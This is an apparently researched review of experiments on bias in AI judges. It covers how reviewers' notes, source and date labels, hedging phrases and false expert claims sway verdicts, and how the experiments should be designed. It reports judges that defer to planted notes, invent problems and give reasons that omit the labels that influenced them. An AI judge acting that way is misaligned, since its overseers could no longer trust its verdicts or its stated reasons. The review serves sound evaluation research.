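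Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, studied this with a model and a behavioural experiment. Both supported the idea that when one error is more serious than another, people make more of the less serious error and so fewer of the more serious one. This weakens the argument that a dangerous world must have given animals exaggerated beliefs about danger, since accurate beliefs and a cautious threshold for acting would have protected them too.

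Verdicts alone can fail to distinguish extra weight on unfavourable cues from a lower threshold for condemning work. According to *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, shifting all the evidence in one direction can produce the same choices as shifting the criterion in the other. With an AI judge, an experimenter can separate these explanations by comparing verdicts with and without an unfavourable cue. A lower threshold raises the rate of condemnation in every condition, including the baseline, while extra weight on unfavourable cues affects verdicts only when such a cue is present.

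### Cues without information, matched in strength

In real use, the likelihood ratio of a reviewer's note is usually unknown. Experimenters avoid this problem by attaching cues without regard to the quality of the work. The likelihood ratio within the experiment is then 1, so the correct shift is zero in both directions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses texts of matched quality and varies the source label separately from the true source. In an analysis that excluded the two judges worst at telling texts apart, the label had an estimated effect of 0.47 on the average rating, while the true source had an estimated effect of 0.08, which could be due to chance.

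The judge isn't told that the cue is arbitrary. Outside an experiment, a note that only 19% of reviewers rated an answer highly is probably evidence that the answer is poor. A judge that lowers its score may therefore be applying a sensible rule in an artificial situation.

Xu and colleagues try to rule this out with human raters. For each kind of cue, three graduate students compared 250 pairs of answers, one version with the cue and one without, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. For four kinds of cue, including claims about earlier reviewers, the average ratings of overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99. But the raters saw both versions together and could tell that the substance was the same, while the judge saw one version at a time. A closer comparison would show each person only one version too. Researchers could also tell the judge that a coin toss decided which label each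 answer got. The label would then carry no information about quality, so the judge would have no good reason to mark down answers with the negative label.

The favourable and unfavourable cues also have to be equally strong. Even when neither carries information in the experiment, a judge that generally relies on notes will react more to the one that would be stronger evidence if it were true. Some of Xu and colleagues' pairs are unequal. One attributes the answer to "an LGBTQ+ advocate" in the favourable version and to "a known extremist" in the unfavourable one. Another contrasts an answer that has been "carefully revised and professionally refined" with raw AI output that no human has reviewed. To match cues better, experimenters could ask people, or the judge itself, how often good and bad work would receive each note, and choose pairs with equal and opposite log-odds.

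Another way is to count. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The prompt included four worked examples, each with a verdict. One set had three acceptances and one rejection, another had the reverse, and two were balanced. The model judged the same 200 answers with each set.

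On one of the two test collections, the annotators' consensus was that 56.5% of the answers were acceptable, so the judge's acceptance rate could rise or fall. The judge accepted 55% or 56% of the answers when its examples were balanced, 58% when they were mostly rejections and 86% when they were mostly acceptances. The two imbalances were equally strong, but only the one towards acceptance had much effect, which is the opposite of a negativity bias. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because there was only one set of examples for each imbalance and the set with mostly acceptances also had a different mix of question types.

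Another control is a neutral text of about the same length, since any addition to a prompt can change a verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested ordinary AI judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Some prompts included a note that gave an identity, such as "refugee", to the assistant that wrote an answer. For the typical decision model, these notes changed about 3 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the control note, with the identity "software engineer", changed about 4. Without this control, the effect of adding a sentence would have looked like a slight prejudice. Similarly, in Brown and colleagues' experiments on reviewers' notes, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length.

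"Beyond chance" here refers to a measure that Lukassen and colleagues call the excess. It is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change when the original prompt is sent a second time. Subtracting the second share can change a comparison considerably. The typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 language model judge in eight of eleven tests when all changed verdicts were counted, but in only three when measured by the excess.

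Some common measures also leave out the direction of the change. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of scores that change and the average absolute change. On one test collection, adding a model answer worth 5 out of 5 to the prompt changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores, with an average absolute change of 0.56 points across all scores. Both figures would be the same whether the scores had risen or fallen, so Li and colleagues examine the distribution of scores separately.

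Swapping labels has a related limitation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swaps the labels. The judges favour whichever answer has the newer date, but the swap can't show whether they reward the new date or penalise the old one. Telling these apart would require a third condition with no dates.

### How headroom creates a false asymmetry

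Equally strong cues can seem unequal if the baseline is near either end of the scale. The table shows what happens when a favourable cue and an unfavourable cue each shift a judge by one unit of log-odds.

| Baseline approval | With the favourable cue | With the unfavourable cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% (+6 points) | 77% (−13 points) |
| 50% | 73% (+23 points) | 27% (−23 points) |
| 10% | 23% (+13 points) | 4% (−6 points) |

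The cues are equally strong in every row. Yet a lenient judge that approves 90% of work appears to react twice as much to bad cues as to good ones, and a strict judge that approves 10% appears to do the reverse.

Dividing each shift by the room available is reasonable for comparing cues that push the same way from the same starting point, but it overcorrects when the cues push in opposite directions. Brown and colleagues use this method in an experiment where the judge goes through a fixed list of possible errors and marks which ones an agent made. In their illustration, a judge marks 2 of 12 errors without a cue and 8 with it, so the cue uses up 6 of the remaining 10, or 60% of the room. At a baseline of 90%, the favourable cue in the table uses up 61% of the room above, while the unfavourable one uses up only 15% of the room below. Measured this way, the judge now appears strongly biased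 towards good news.

Log-odds avoid both mistakes, but they can't be used when a judge approves everything or nothing, because the odds are then infinite or zero. A practical way to avoid this is to use work that the judge approves about half the time.

Xu and colleagues left more room for scores to rise by changing the instructions. GPT-4.1's average baseline score was 8.46 out of 10 when it was told simply to be fair and 5.27 when it was told to be very strict. Favourable cues had almost no average effect in either case (−0.01 and +0.02 points). Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.745 points under the fair instruction and 0.36 under the strict one, so the asymmetry remained, but the penalty was about half as large.

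They conclude that this rules out a ceiling effect, which may be too strong. The strict instruction also told the judge that only truly exceptional answers deserve 7 or higher. The new baseline was less than two points below 7, so a favourable label could raise an ordinary answer's score that far only by persuading the judge that the answer was exceptional. Scores could still rise a little under this instruction. Telling another judge, Llama-3.1-8B, that an answer had been carefully revised raised its scores by about 0.8 on average. So lack of room probably isn't the whole explanation, but a better test would use an instruction that lowered scores without reserving the top of the scale for exceptional answers.

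### What the harmful flip rate can hide

The harmful flip rate deals with part of this problem because it counts only verdicts that the judge got right without the cue. If a judge passes 90 of 100 good runs and fails 50 of 100 bad ones, the rate for a false failure note is calculated over the 90 good runs it passed, and the rate for a false success note over the 50 bad runs it failed. Brown and colleagues argue that this makes the two directions comparable, so any gap between the rates reflects a real directional bias.

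The harmful flip rate adjusts for how many verdicts were correct to begin with, but not for how close they were to being wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge correctly passes 100 good runs, 40 with 65% confidence and 60 with 95% confidence. It also correctly fails 100 bad runs, 10 with 65% confidence and 90 with 95% confidence. A false note that shifts the judge by one unit of log-odds toward the wrong verdict overturns every verdict held with less than 73% confidence. The harmful flip rate is then 40% for failure notes and 10% for success notes, even though the notes are equally strong.

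A verdict's distance from the threshold strongly affects whether a cue flips it. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. In their statistical model, each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. But emotional wording, or a made-up citation added to the better answer, could overturn even confident verdicts.

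It may also explain an exception in Brown and colleagues' results. False failure notes did more damage than false success notes on four of their five collections of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, false success notes did more damage, with a harmful flip rate of 36% compared with 21% for failure notes. One reason they suggest is that the runs there contain passing tests, which may be harder to persuade a judge to disregard. If so, the judge was surer of its good verdicts on those tasks, and perhaps less sure of them on the others. Comparing good and bad runs on which the judge had been equally confident could test this.

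A judge that gives probabilities allows a more direct measurement. With four of the kinds of cue in Lukassen and colleagues' study, the typical decision model's probability shifted by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts without changing the verdict. The verdict changed about as often. Repeating the prompt moved the probability by only 0.003. A flip rate would miss the shifts that left the verdict unchanged, although they would matter to anyone using the probability as a reward in training.

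The harmful flip rate also leaves out the wrong verdicts that cues correct. Across all five of Brown and colleagues' collections, notes that contradicted Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned 78 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 81 wrong verdicts into correct ones. Its overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 74.7% to 75.1%.

### Asking the question both ways round

If a judge answers "no" to "Did the agent succeed?" more often after a bad cue, it may be rating the work lower, or it may just be more inclined to write "no". Asking "Did the agent fail?" distinguishes the two explanations, because a lower rating would then lead to more "yes" answers.

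Suppose an unfavourable cue raises the log-odds of a bad verdict by 0.9 when "no" is the bad answer, and by 0.3 when the question is reversed so that "yes" is. If the cue's effect on the judge's opinion of the work and its effect on the tendency to answer "no" simply add up, the first is the average, 0.6, and the second is half the difference, 0.3. A judge whose shift changed sign when the question was reversed would be responding mainly to the word.

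The concern is realistic because some judges choose a verdict by comparing the probabilities of words. The judge in Ahmad and colleagues' study returns "Yes" or "No", whichever is more probable. Ahmad and colleagues think the examples in the prompt raised the probability of the word "Yes" itself. In a long conversation, a judge that has just written "no" ten times could likewise become more likely to write "no" again.

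Brown and colleagues come close to reversing the question, because their judge reports failure by answering "no" when it assesses the whole task but "present" when it goes through the list of errors. Unfavourable notes made the judge harsher in both formats, which is evidence against the explanation that it simply prefers to answer "no". However, the list of errors had no favourable counterpart, so this doesn't test whether the judge weighs bad signals more than good ones.

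Pairwise judges need a similar check for the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues run the judge on both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels any preference for a position but takes twice as many judge calls.

### A checklist for a claimed asymmetry

- If the cue was informative, has anyone estimated its likelihood ratio in each direction? If not, the asymmetry may be correct.
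- Would the two cues mean equally much if they were true?
- Is there a baseline verdict, a repeat of the baseline and a neutral text of similar length?
- How much room did the baseline leave on each side, and does the asymmetry remain in log-odds?
- For flip rates, was the judge equally confident about the good work and the bad work beforehand?
- Does the result hold when a bad verdict is a "yes"?
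- Did the experimenters put each cue where it could do harm? Lukassen and colleagues' decision models marked down answers with invented citations. With the citation on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. With the citation on the better answer, it fell to 41%. Testing only the worse answer would have made this look like good judgement.
- Which cues went into the average? For Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues report an average favourable effect of +0.24 points over five kinds of cue. Over all seven kinds it is +0.07, because two supposedly favourable cues lowered the scores.
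- How many wordings or examples did the experimenters try? In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments with a single worked example, measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example they drew. The model writing the answers saw the example as well, so not all of that variation came from the judge.
- How many verdicts lie behind the percentage? The highest harmful flip rate in Brown and colleagues' experiments, 77% for the open model Qwen3-235B on database tasks, is 36 verdicts out of 47.

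## Favourable and unfavourable labels attached to an answer

Xu and colleagues tested good and bad labels on the same set of answers. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects ranging from school mathematics to medicine and social reasoning, and had a pool of six language models answer them. They then made 14 altered versions of every answer, one favourable and one unfavourable for each of seven kinds of cue. Seven AI judges, told to be very strict and reply only with a number, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

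All seven judges reacted more to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.85 and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B) for the three mid-sized open models, and by between 0.36 (GPT-4.1) and 0.69 points for the other four judges. Favourable cues raised it by between 0.02 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.24 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and for three judges the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues liken this to negativity bias in people, but the averages combine labels that had very different effects.

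### The seven kinds of cue

The table shows the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's score across all 4,500 questions, from a baseline of 5.84. The last column shows the asymmetry, which is the loss minus the gain.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Most rated it highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 | 2.02 |
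| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 | 1.13 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 | 0.77 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 | 0.44 |
| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Bitter | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 | −0.20 |

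Reported disapproval by reviewers lowered scores more than any other label. Reported approval also lowered scores, on all nine benchmarks. Perhaps the judge treats a note that 96% of reviewers liked an answer as an attempt to influence the score, but the experiment doesn't test this. The claim of careful revision was the only favourable label that raised scores by a large amount, and it changed them more than its unfavourable counterpart did.

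Several of the penalties depended on the subject. "Citation needed" tags lowered scores by 1.25 points on a test of biomedical knowledge but only 0.32 on a test of social reasoning. The extremist label lowered scores by about 2 points on the two benchmarks on social situations and prejudice, and by between 0.55 and 0.77 on the other seven. These differences suggest that the judge reacts to a label when it seems relevant to the question, because a general tendency to penalise negative labels wouldn't by itself produce them.

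A bitter tone barely lowered an answer's score, even when the answer called a patch of moss "wretched" and the forest around it "miserable". But in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, tone was one of the most powerful cues. When they gave the better of two answers an emotional tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the language model judges of 2026. Their judges had to choose between two answers that both reached the right result, so style could easily decide the choice. A judge that scores one answer at a time may base its score mostly on whether the answer is correct.

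### Which labels go into the average

Xu and colleagues excluded the two supposedly favourable labels that lowered scores, reviewers' approval and the author's identity, from their favourable averages. They don't mention a similar exclusion from the unfavourable averages.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the published figures allow a comparison of favourable and unfavourable labels of the same kinds. Across all seven kinds, favourable labels raised the score by an average of 0.07 points and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.70, an asymmetry of 0.63. Across the five kinds in the favourable average, the figures are 0.23 and 0.48, an asymmetry of about 0.26. The first comparison is fairer, because dropping labels on the basis of their results is hard to justify. But about 70% of the asymmetry across all seven comes from the other two kinds, whose favourable and unfavourable versions both lowered the score.

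If both favourable and unfavourable labels lower the score, the judge may be reacting partly to the presence of a label and partly to its content. Suppose that any note about reviewers' ratings lowers an answer's score by 1.01 points, and that the note's content then raises or lowers the score by 0.55. Approval would lower the score by 0.46 and disapproval by 1.56, as in the table, even though the judge gives good and bad ratings equal weight. A neutral note, such as "Several reviewers have read this answer", would test this explanation, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one. The bracketed format alone can't explain the lower scores, because the claim of careful revision had the same format and raised scores.

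### Are the paired labels equally strong?

Under the strict instruction, the baselines were between 5.3 and 5.7, so scores had some room to rise or fall. A bigger problem is that the paired labels may not be equally strong. In one pair, 96% of reviewers rated the answer highly in the favourable version and 19% in the unfavourable one. The favourable figure is further from 50%, but if reviewers usually approve of most answers, 96% is close to normal and 19% is unusual. The citation cues are more clearly unequal. In Xu and colleagues' example, the favourable version has one invented reference, while the unfavourable version has two "citation needed" tags and a note that no source supports the claims.

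A label should affect an AI judge only to the extent that it is unexpected. Capable models wrote all the answers, so the label "GPT-4" adds little to what the text already suggests, while GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, is a surprising author for a competent answer. The unfavourable revision label describes what AI judges mostly grade, which is raw AI output that no human has reviewed, so the favourable label, careful professional revision, is the more surprising of the two. Consistent with this, the unfavourable label had the larger effect among the source labels, and the favourable label had the larger effect among the revision labels. This fits the diagnosticity explanation of human impressions, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation of two results. A proper test would have the judge estimate in advance how often each label will appear.

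Experimenters can also be wrong about which version is favourable. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language model judges marked down padded answers, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The 2026 judges also marked down answers with invented citations. The favourable citation in Xu and colleagues' experiment was invented too, so its average gain of 0.02 points may combine a reward for including a reference with a penalty because this one looked doubtful.

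### Changing the score from inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect of labels inside three open models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For every word or word fragment, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. The experiment had four steps.

1. They ran the judge on each answer with and without a label. At every layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last word fragment before the score.
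2. They kept the pairs in which the label had moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction, and subtracted the unlabelled hidden state from the labelled one. The typical difference for a kind of label is its bias direction.
3. They gave the judge an unlabelled answer, added the bias direction to the hidden state at one layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. They gave the judge an answer with an unfavourable label and subtracted the direction instead.

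The third and fourth steps use one formula:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *α* × bias direction

The direction has a length of 1, so *α* sets how far the hidden state moves. A positive *α* adds the direction and a negative one subtracts it. Xu and colleagues looked for the value with the largest effect among those that kept at least 93% of the replies valid scores and preserved the order of the answers at least as well as a written label did.

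They also estimated the direction by finding the boundary that best separates unlabelled hidden states from the most strongly displaced labelled ones. The directions from the two methods had a similarity of between 0.55 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would score close to 0, so the two estimates partly agree.

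Adding the direction for reviewers' disapproval shifted Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 3.43 points, about twice as much as the written note did (1.66). Subtracting it from answers that carried the note removed 61% of the difference between their scores and the unlabelled scores. The figure was 62% for "citation needed" tags and 52% for the unreviewed-output note. Xu and colleagues describe this as restoring near-baseline scores, but that overstates the result, because 38% to 48% of the difference remained.

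A large enough change to the hidden state might upset the scoring whatever its direction. To test this, one control added random directions at the same layer and strength. For reviewers' disapproval, these moved the scores by only 0.31 points on average. Across six kinds of label, the bias direction moved scores between 6 and 11 times as far as the random ones. Another control replaced the disapproval direction with the bias directions of other labels. These moved the scores by 1.38 points on average, more than a random direction but much less than the disapproval direction. So the labels seem to share part of their effect on the hidden state, perhaps a part related to low scores in general, while the rest is specific to each label.

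These results show that a change along the bias direction is sufficient to change the score, but not that written labels normally work this way. A label could lower the score through some other part of the hidden state. If scores also depend on the bias direction, subtracting it would still raise the score and offset the penalty, without changing how the label causes it. A stricter test would keep the label in the prompt, reset only the component along the bias direction to its value without the label, and check whether the penalty disappeared. Xu and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they claim only sufficiency.

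The hidden states can help predict unfair scores, but they are less useful for explaining why bad labels have the larger effect. They do make it less likely that the judge fails to register good labels. In a map of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, most labelled answers lay far from the unlabelled ones, for the two favourable cues as well as the two unfavourable ones. The judge can also raise its scores. Adding the direction for careful revision to its hidden states raised them by 0.85 points, compared with 0.38 for the written claim in the same test.

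### Labels for source and date

Other experimenters have attached labels to two competing answers and then swapped them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added sentences giving, for example, the date or author of each text. They measured how much more often a judge picked the first text when it had the better label than when it had the worse one. In *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers, GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a difference of 30 percentage points.

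The labels for date and education had the largest effects. Swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed Qwen3-235B's by 74. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's choices changed by 16 and 8 points. Judges also preferred human authors to language models, usually by a smaller margin. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects in no consistent direction.

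Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice. On average, these reasons mentioned the label in about 10% of verdicts on explanations and 2% of verdicts on stories. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in only 13% of its verdicts on stories, where that label changed its choices by 74 points. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its verdicts on explanations, where that label changed its choices by 3 points. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to which labels influenced it, since they may omit a label that mattered or mention one that had little effect.

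Comparing each label with a neutral one can help separate rewards from penalties. GPT-4o preferred explanations labelled as coming from an expert to those from "an unknown source" by 18 points, those from a human by 7 and those from a language model by 4. All three labels would be rewards if "an unknown source" were neutral, but a judge may regard a missing author as a bad sign. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) provides some evidence of this from 90 texts that differed only in the label in their filename. The judges had a small but persistent preference for texts labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and texts with no informative label often scored lower than either.

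Even the less popular label raised scores relative to no information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels mainly take points away. Xu and colleagues' judges added almost no points for the label "GPT-4" and took points off for "GPT-2". Both findings can be true, since "GPT-2" is a much less favourable label than "language model", but they show how much the asymmetry depends on the baseline and the label.

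Praise within a label doesn't always help either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged literary style. People picked the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped, so that it appeared to be human work. The AI models also favoured the human label, and about as strongly when the other label credited "an award-winning AI". The award may not have seemed credible.

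Judges also score work higher when it is labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, texts labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and texts labelled as another author's about 4.5, regardless of who had actually written them. The comparison included no unlabelled texts, so the gap could mean that the "own" label raised scores, that the "other" label lowered them, or both.

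Newer judges seem less sensitive to such labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three AI models to evaluate comments containing logical fallacies. Some comments were labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both, and others had no label. The labels swayed the people, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly stable evaluations. This may be because spotting a fallacy depends less on taste than judging a story does. But the judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) also hardly reacted to famous model names or claimed majorities, on questions that included role play and other open-ended tasks. However, the claimed majority in that study always backed the worse answer, and the judges were never told that most people disliked an answer, which was the most damaging cue in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

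### Answers that admit uncertainty

An answer's own wording can also carry a cue. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts. Five judges, all models that are now old, used the question and a reference answer to decide whether each answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

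| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Uncertain phrases lowered acceptance most, and confident ones never raised it. Most baseline acceptance rates had little room to rise, but confident phrases lowered acceptance even where there was plenty. Llama-3-8B wrongly accepted 53% of incorrect answers with no added phrase, 38% with a confident phrase and 13% with an uncertain one. The experiment had no neutral phrase, so part of the effect may come from adding any phrase at all, as with reviewers' ratings.

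Marking down a hesitant answer is often reasonable, because people and models tend to hesitate when they are more likely to be wrong. But in this test the judge could compare the answer with the reference, so the hesitation was no further evidence of whether the facts were right. Hesitation barely affected the nine people who did the same task on a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for uncertain ones. One could still argue for marking down "I cannot provide a definitive answer" because it doesn't commit to an answer, but the human graders evidently didn't apply that rule.

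The size of the penalty depended on the task. When the judges assessed single answers, uncertain phrases lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers by 19 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 5. When they had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and that answer contained the uncertain phrase, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 19. Lee and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained uncertain phrases. Such phrases had hardly affected its judgments when it had a reference answer.

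A later study of job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), found a similar preference. Language models gave candidates' hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, and every model tested preferred the confident versions. This preference isn't clearly a mistake, since an employer may have reasons to value confidence that a fact-checker lacks. The comparison included no answers that were neither hedged nor confident, so the 0.67-point gap could be a penalty for hedging, a reward for confidence, or some of each.

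## Notes and scores from earlier reviewers

When Brown and colleagues showed agentic judges a false note from a supposed expert, the judges abandoned about a quarter of their correct verdicts, even though they could test the work themselves and had little need to rely on earlier reviewers' opinions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, judged about 980 finished agent runs. The runs came from five collections of tasks. Three are from the benchmark AJ-Bench and involve databases (Postgres), files (Filesystem) and web research (Deep Search). The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software problems. Automatic checks determined which runs had succeeded.

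Each judge first assessed a run three times without a note. It then received a note that a confident expert had reached the opposite of its majority verdict, finding either that some requirements were unmet or that all were met.

### "Failed" against "succeeded"

The table shows the harmful flip rate for each kind of note.

| Tasks | Good runs failed after a failure note | Bad runs passed after a success note |
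|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five collections, the judges were much easier to talk out of approving good work than out of rejecting bad work. Brown and colleagues suggest that the fifth, a widely used software benchmark, was an exception because its runs include passing tests and because the judges may have seen it in training. Having seen it wouldn't obviously reverse the pattern, since a judge that remembers the correct fix should recognise bad work more easily as well as good.

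The 36% is also based on few verdicts. Across the four judges, notes overturned 332 of 1,537 correct verdicts on the software tasks, or 21.6%. This is almost the same as the rate for failure notes alone, so nearly all of the correct verdicts must have been approvals. If the rates in the table pool the four judges, the 36% is a share of only about 10 to 110 correct rejections.

The software tasks also distort the comparison between judges, because they supply more than half of the correct verdicts. Each cell below gives the rate for failure notes, then the rate for success notes.

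| Judge | All tasks | Without SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% / 25% | 55% / 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23% / 28% | 55% / 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% / 13% | 33% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 12% |

When all the tasks are pooled, Sonnet looks equally responsive to success and failure notes, and Qwen3 looks slightly more responsive to success notes. Without the software tasks, all four judges respond more to failure notes than to success notes. Brown and colleagues say that pooling carries the reversal on SWE-bench Verified into each judge's total. But leaving those tasks out changes the rates for success notes by at most four points, while Qwen3's rate for failure notes rises by 32. Pooling mainly adds hundreds of good software runs that Sonnet and Qwen3 rarely stopped approving. The pooled figures therefore compare failure notes mostly on software with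 success notes mostly on other tasks.

A judge's accuracy without notes is a poor guide to how well it resists them. Without notes, the four judges' accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 76.3%, with Opus the most accurate. When notes appeared only where they could do harm, Opus fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, and Sonnet to 66.8%, the highest. Sonnet may have had an advantage because it produced the runs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Brown and colleagues suspect that it may have been less likely to condemn its own work.

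### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter by having Sonnet mark errors from a fixed list in failed runs, with and without a note. All the notes were unfavourable.

| What varied | Share of the unmarked errors that the judge added |
|---|---|
| Statement or request | States that the errors are present: 65%. Asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
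| Claimed source | Expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Another AI judge: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
| Placement | System instruction: 77%. User's message after the run: 66%. Inside the record of the run: 43% |

Most of this ordering is sensible, since people would also take an expert more seriously than a quick automated screening, and "definitely" more seriously than "possibly". The judge added more errors when the claim had no named source than when it came from an automated checker, so naming a source can weaken a note. Repeating the claim 25 times inside the record of the run had no more effect than making it once. The size of the effects is harder to defend, because the judge could look for all of these errors itself. However, there was no answer key for the individual errors, so some of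 those it added may have been real.

Much weaker notes also changed verdicts, but less often. In a separate test with all four judges, an unnamed reviewer said they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. Tentative notes like this, again contradicting the judge's first verdict, overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and collections, compared with 31% for the confident expert's notes. The rate for tentative notes ranged from 7% for Sonnet to 14% for Qwen3.

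Some of those flips would probably have happened by chance, and the experiment had no second set of runs without a note to measure how many. Chance can't explain many flips on the software tasks, where even the confident note overturned only 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts. It could explain more on tasks with closer calls, so one in ten is best read as an upper estimate of the hedged remark's effect.

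### How judges come to contradict their own evidence

Brown and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a note leads a judge astray:

- It defers, reaching the right conclusion from its own checks and then giving the verdict in the note.
- It invents support, such as an observation it never made or a requirement the task never set.
- It stops early, as soon as it finds something that seems to confirm the note.

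Three language models classified the flips by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. Deferring accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's (the paper lists Opus as version 4.6 in this analysis and 4.7 elsewhere). Stopping early accounted for 11% of the two Claude judges' flips, so inventing support accounted for roughly a fifth. The other two judges stopped early or invented support more often.

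The judge that counted all 200 migrated rows and then accepted the expert's word was simply deferring. Often the judge also finds a reason for its verdict. In one Filesystem run, it confirmed that the agent moved all 21 files, described the result as "some debatable placements but mostly reasonable", and gave the work 45% for completeness. In another case, an agent identified five East Asian instruments in the Metropolitan Museum's collection but called an erhu, a Chinese fiddle, by the name of its wider family, huqin. Without a note, the judge considered this a minor inaccuracy and passed the answer in two runs out of three. With a failure note, it looked up the same facts and failed the answer all three times.

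Judges can also invent more elaborate problems. In one case, an agent sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then decided that the run had failed because the agent had been working in a backup folder and the real checker would look somewhere else. In fact, the judge had inspected the same folder that the checker used.

The judge that approved an analysis of 12 invented employees had stopped early, after 11 tool calls, compared with 30 when it had no note.

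Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips, all from verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. Their majority label was deferring for 73%, stopping early for 18% and invention for 9%. The models agreed with them on 74% of the cases but chose invention 26 times, while the people chose it 9 times. The models' figures for invention are therefore probably too high, and most of the cases they mislabelled as invention were deferring. This also casts doubt on a finding that judges invent more when a verdict is easy to check. The models attributed 33% of flips on task success to invention, compared with 11% to 19% on open-ended qualities such as robustness, but the people attributed only 9% of the task-success flips they labelled to invention.

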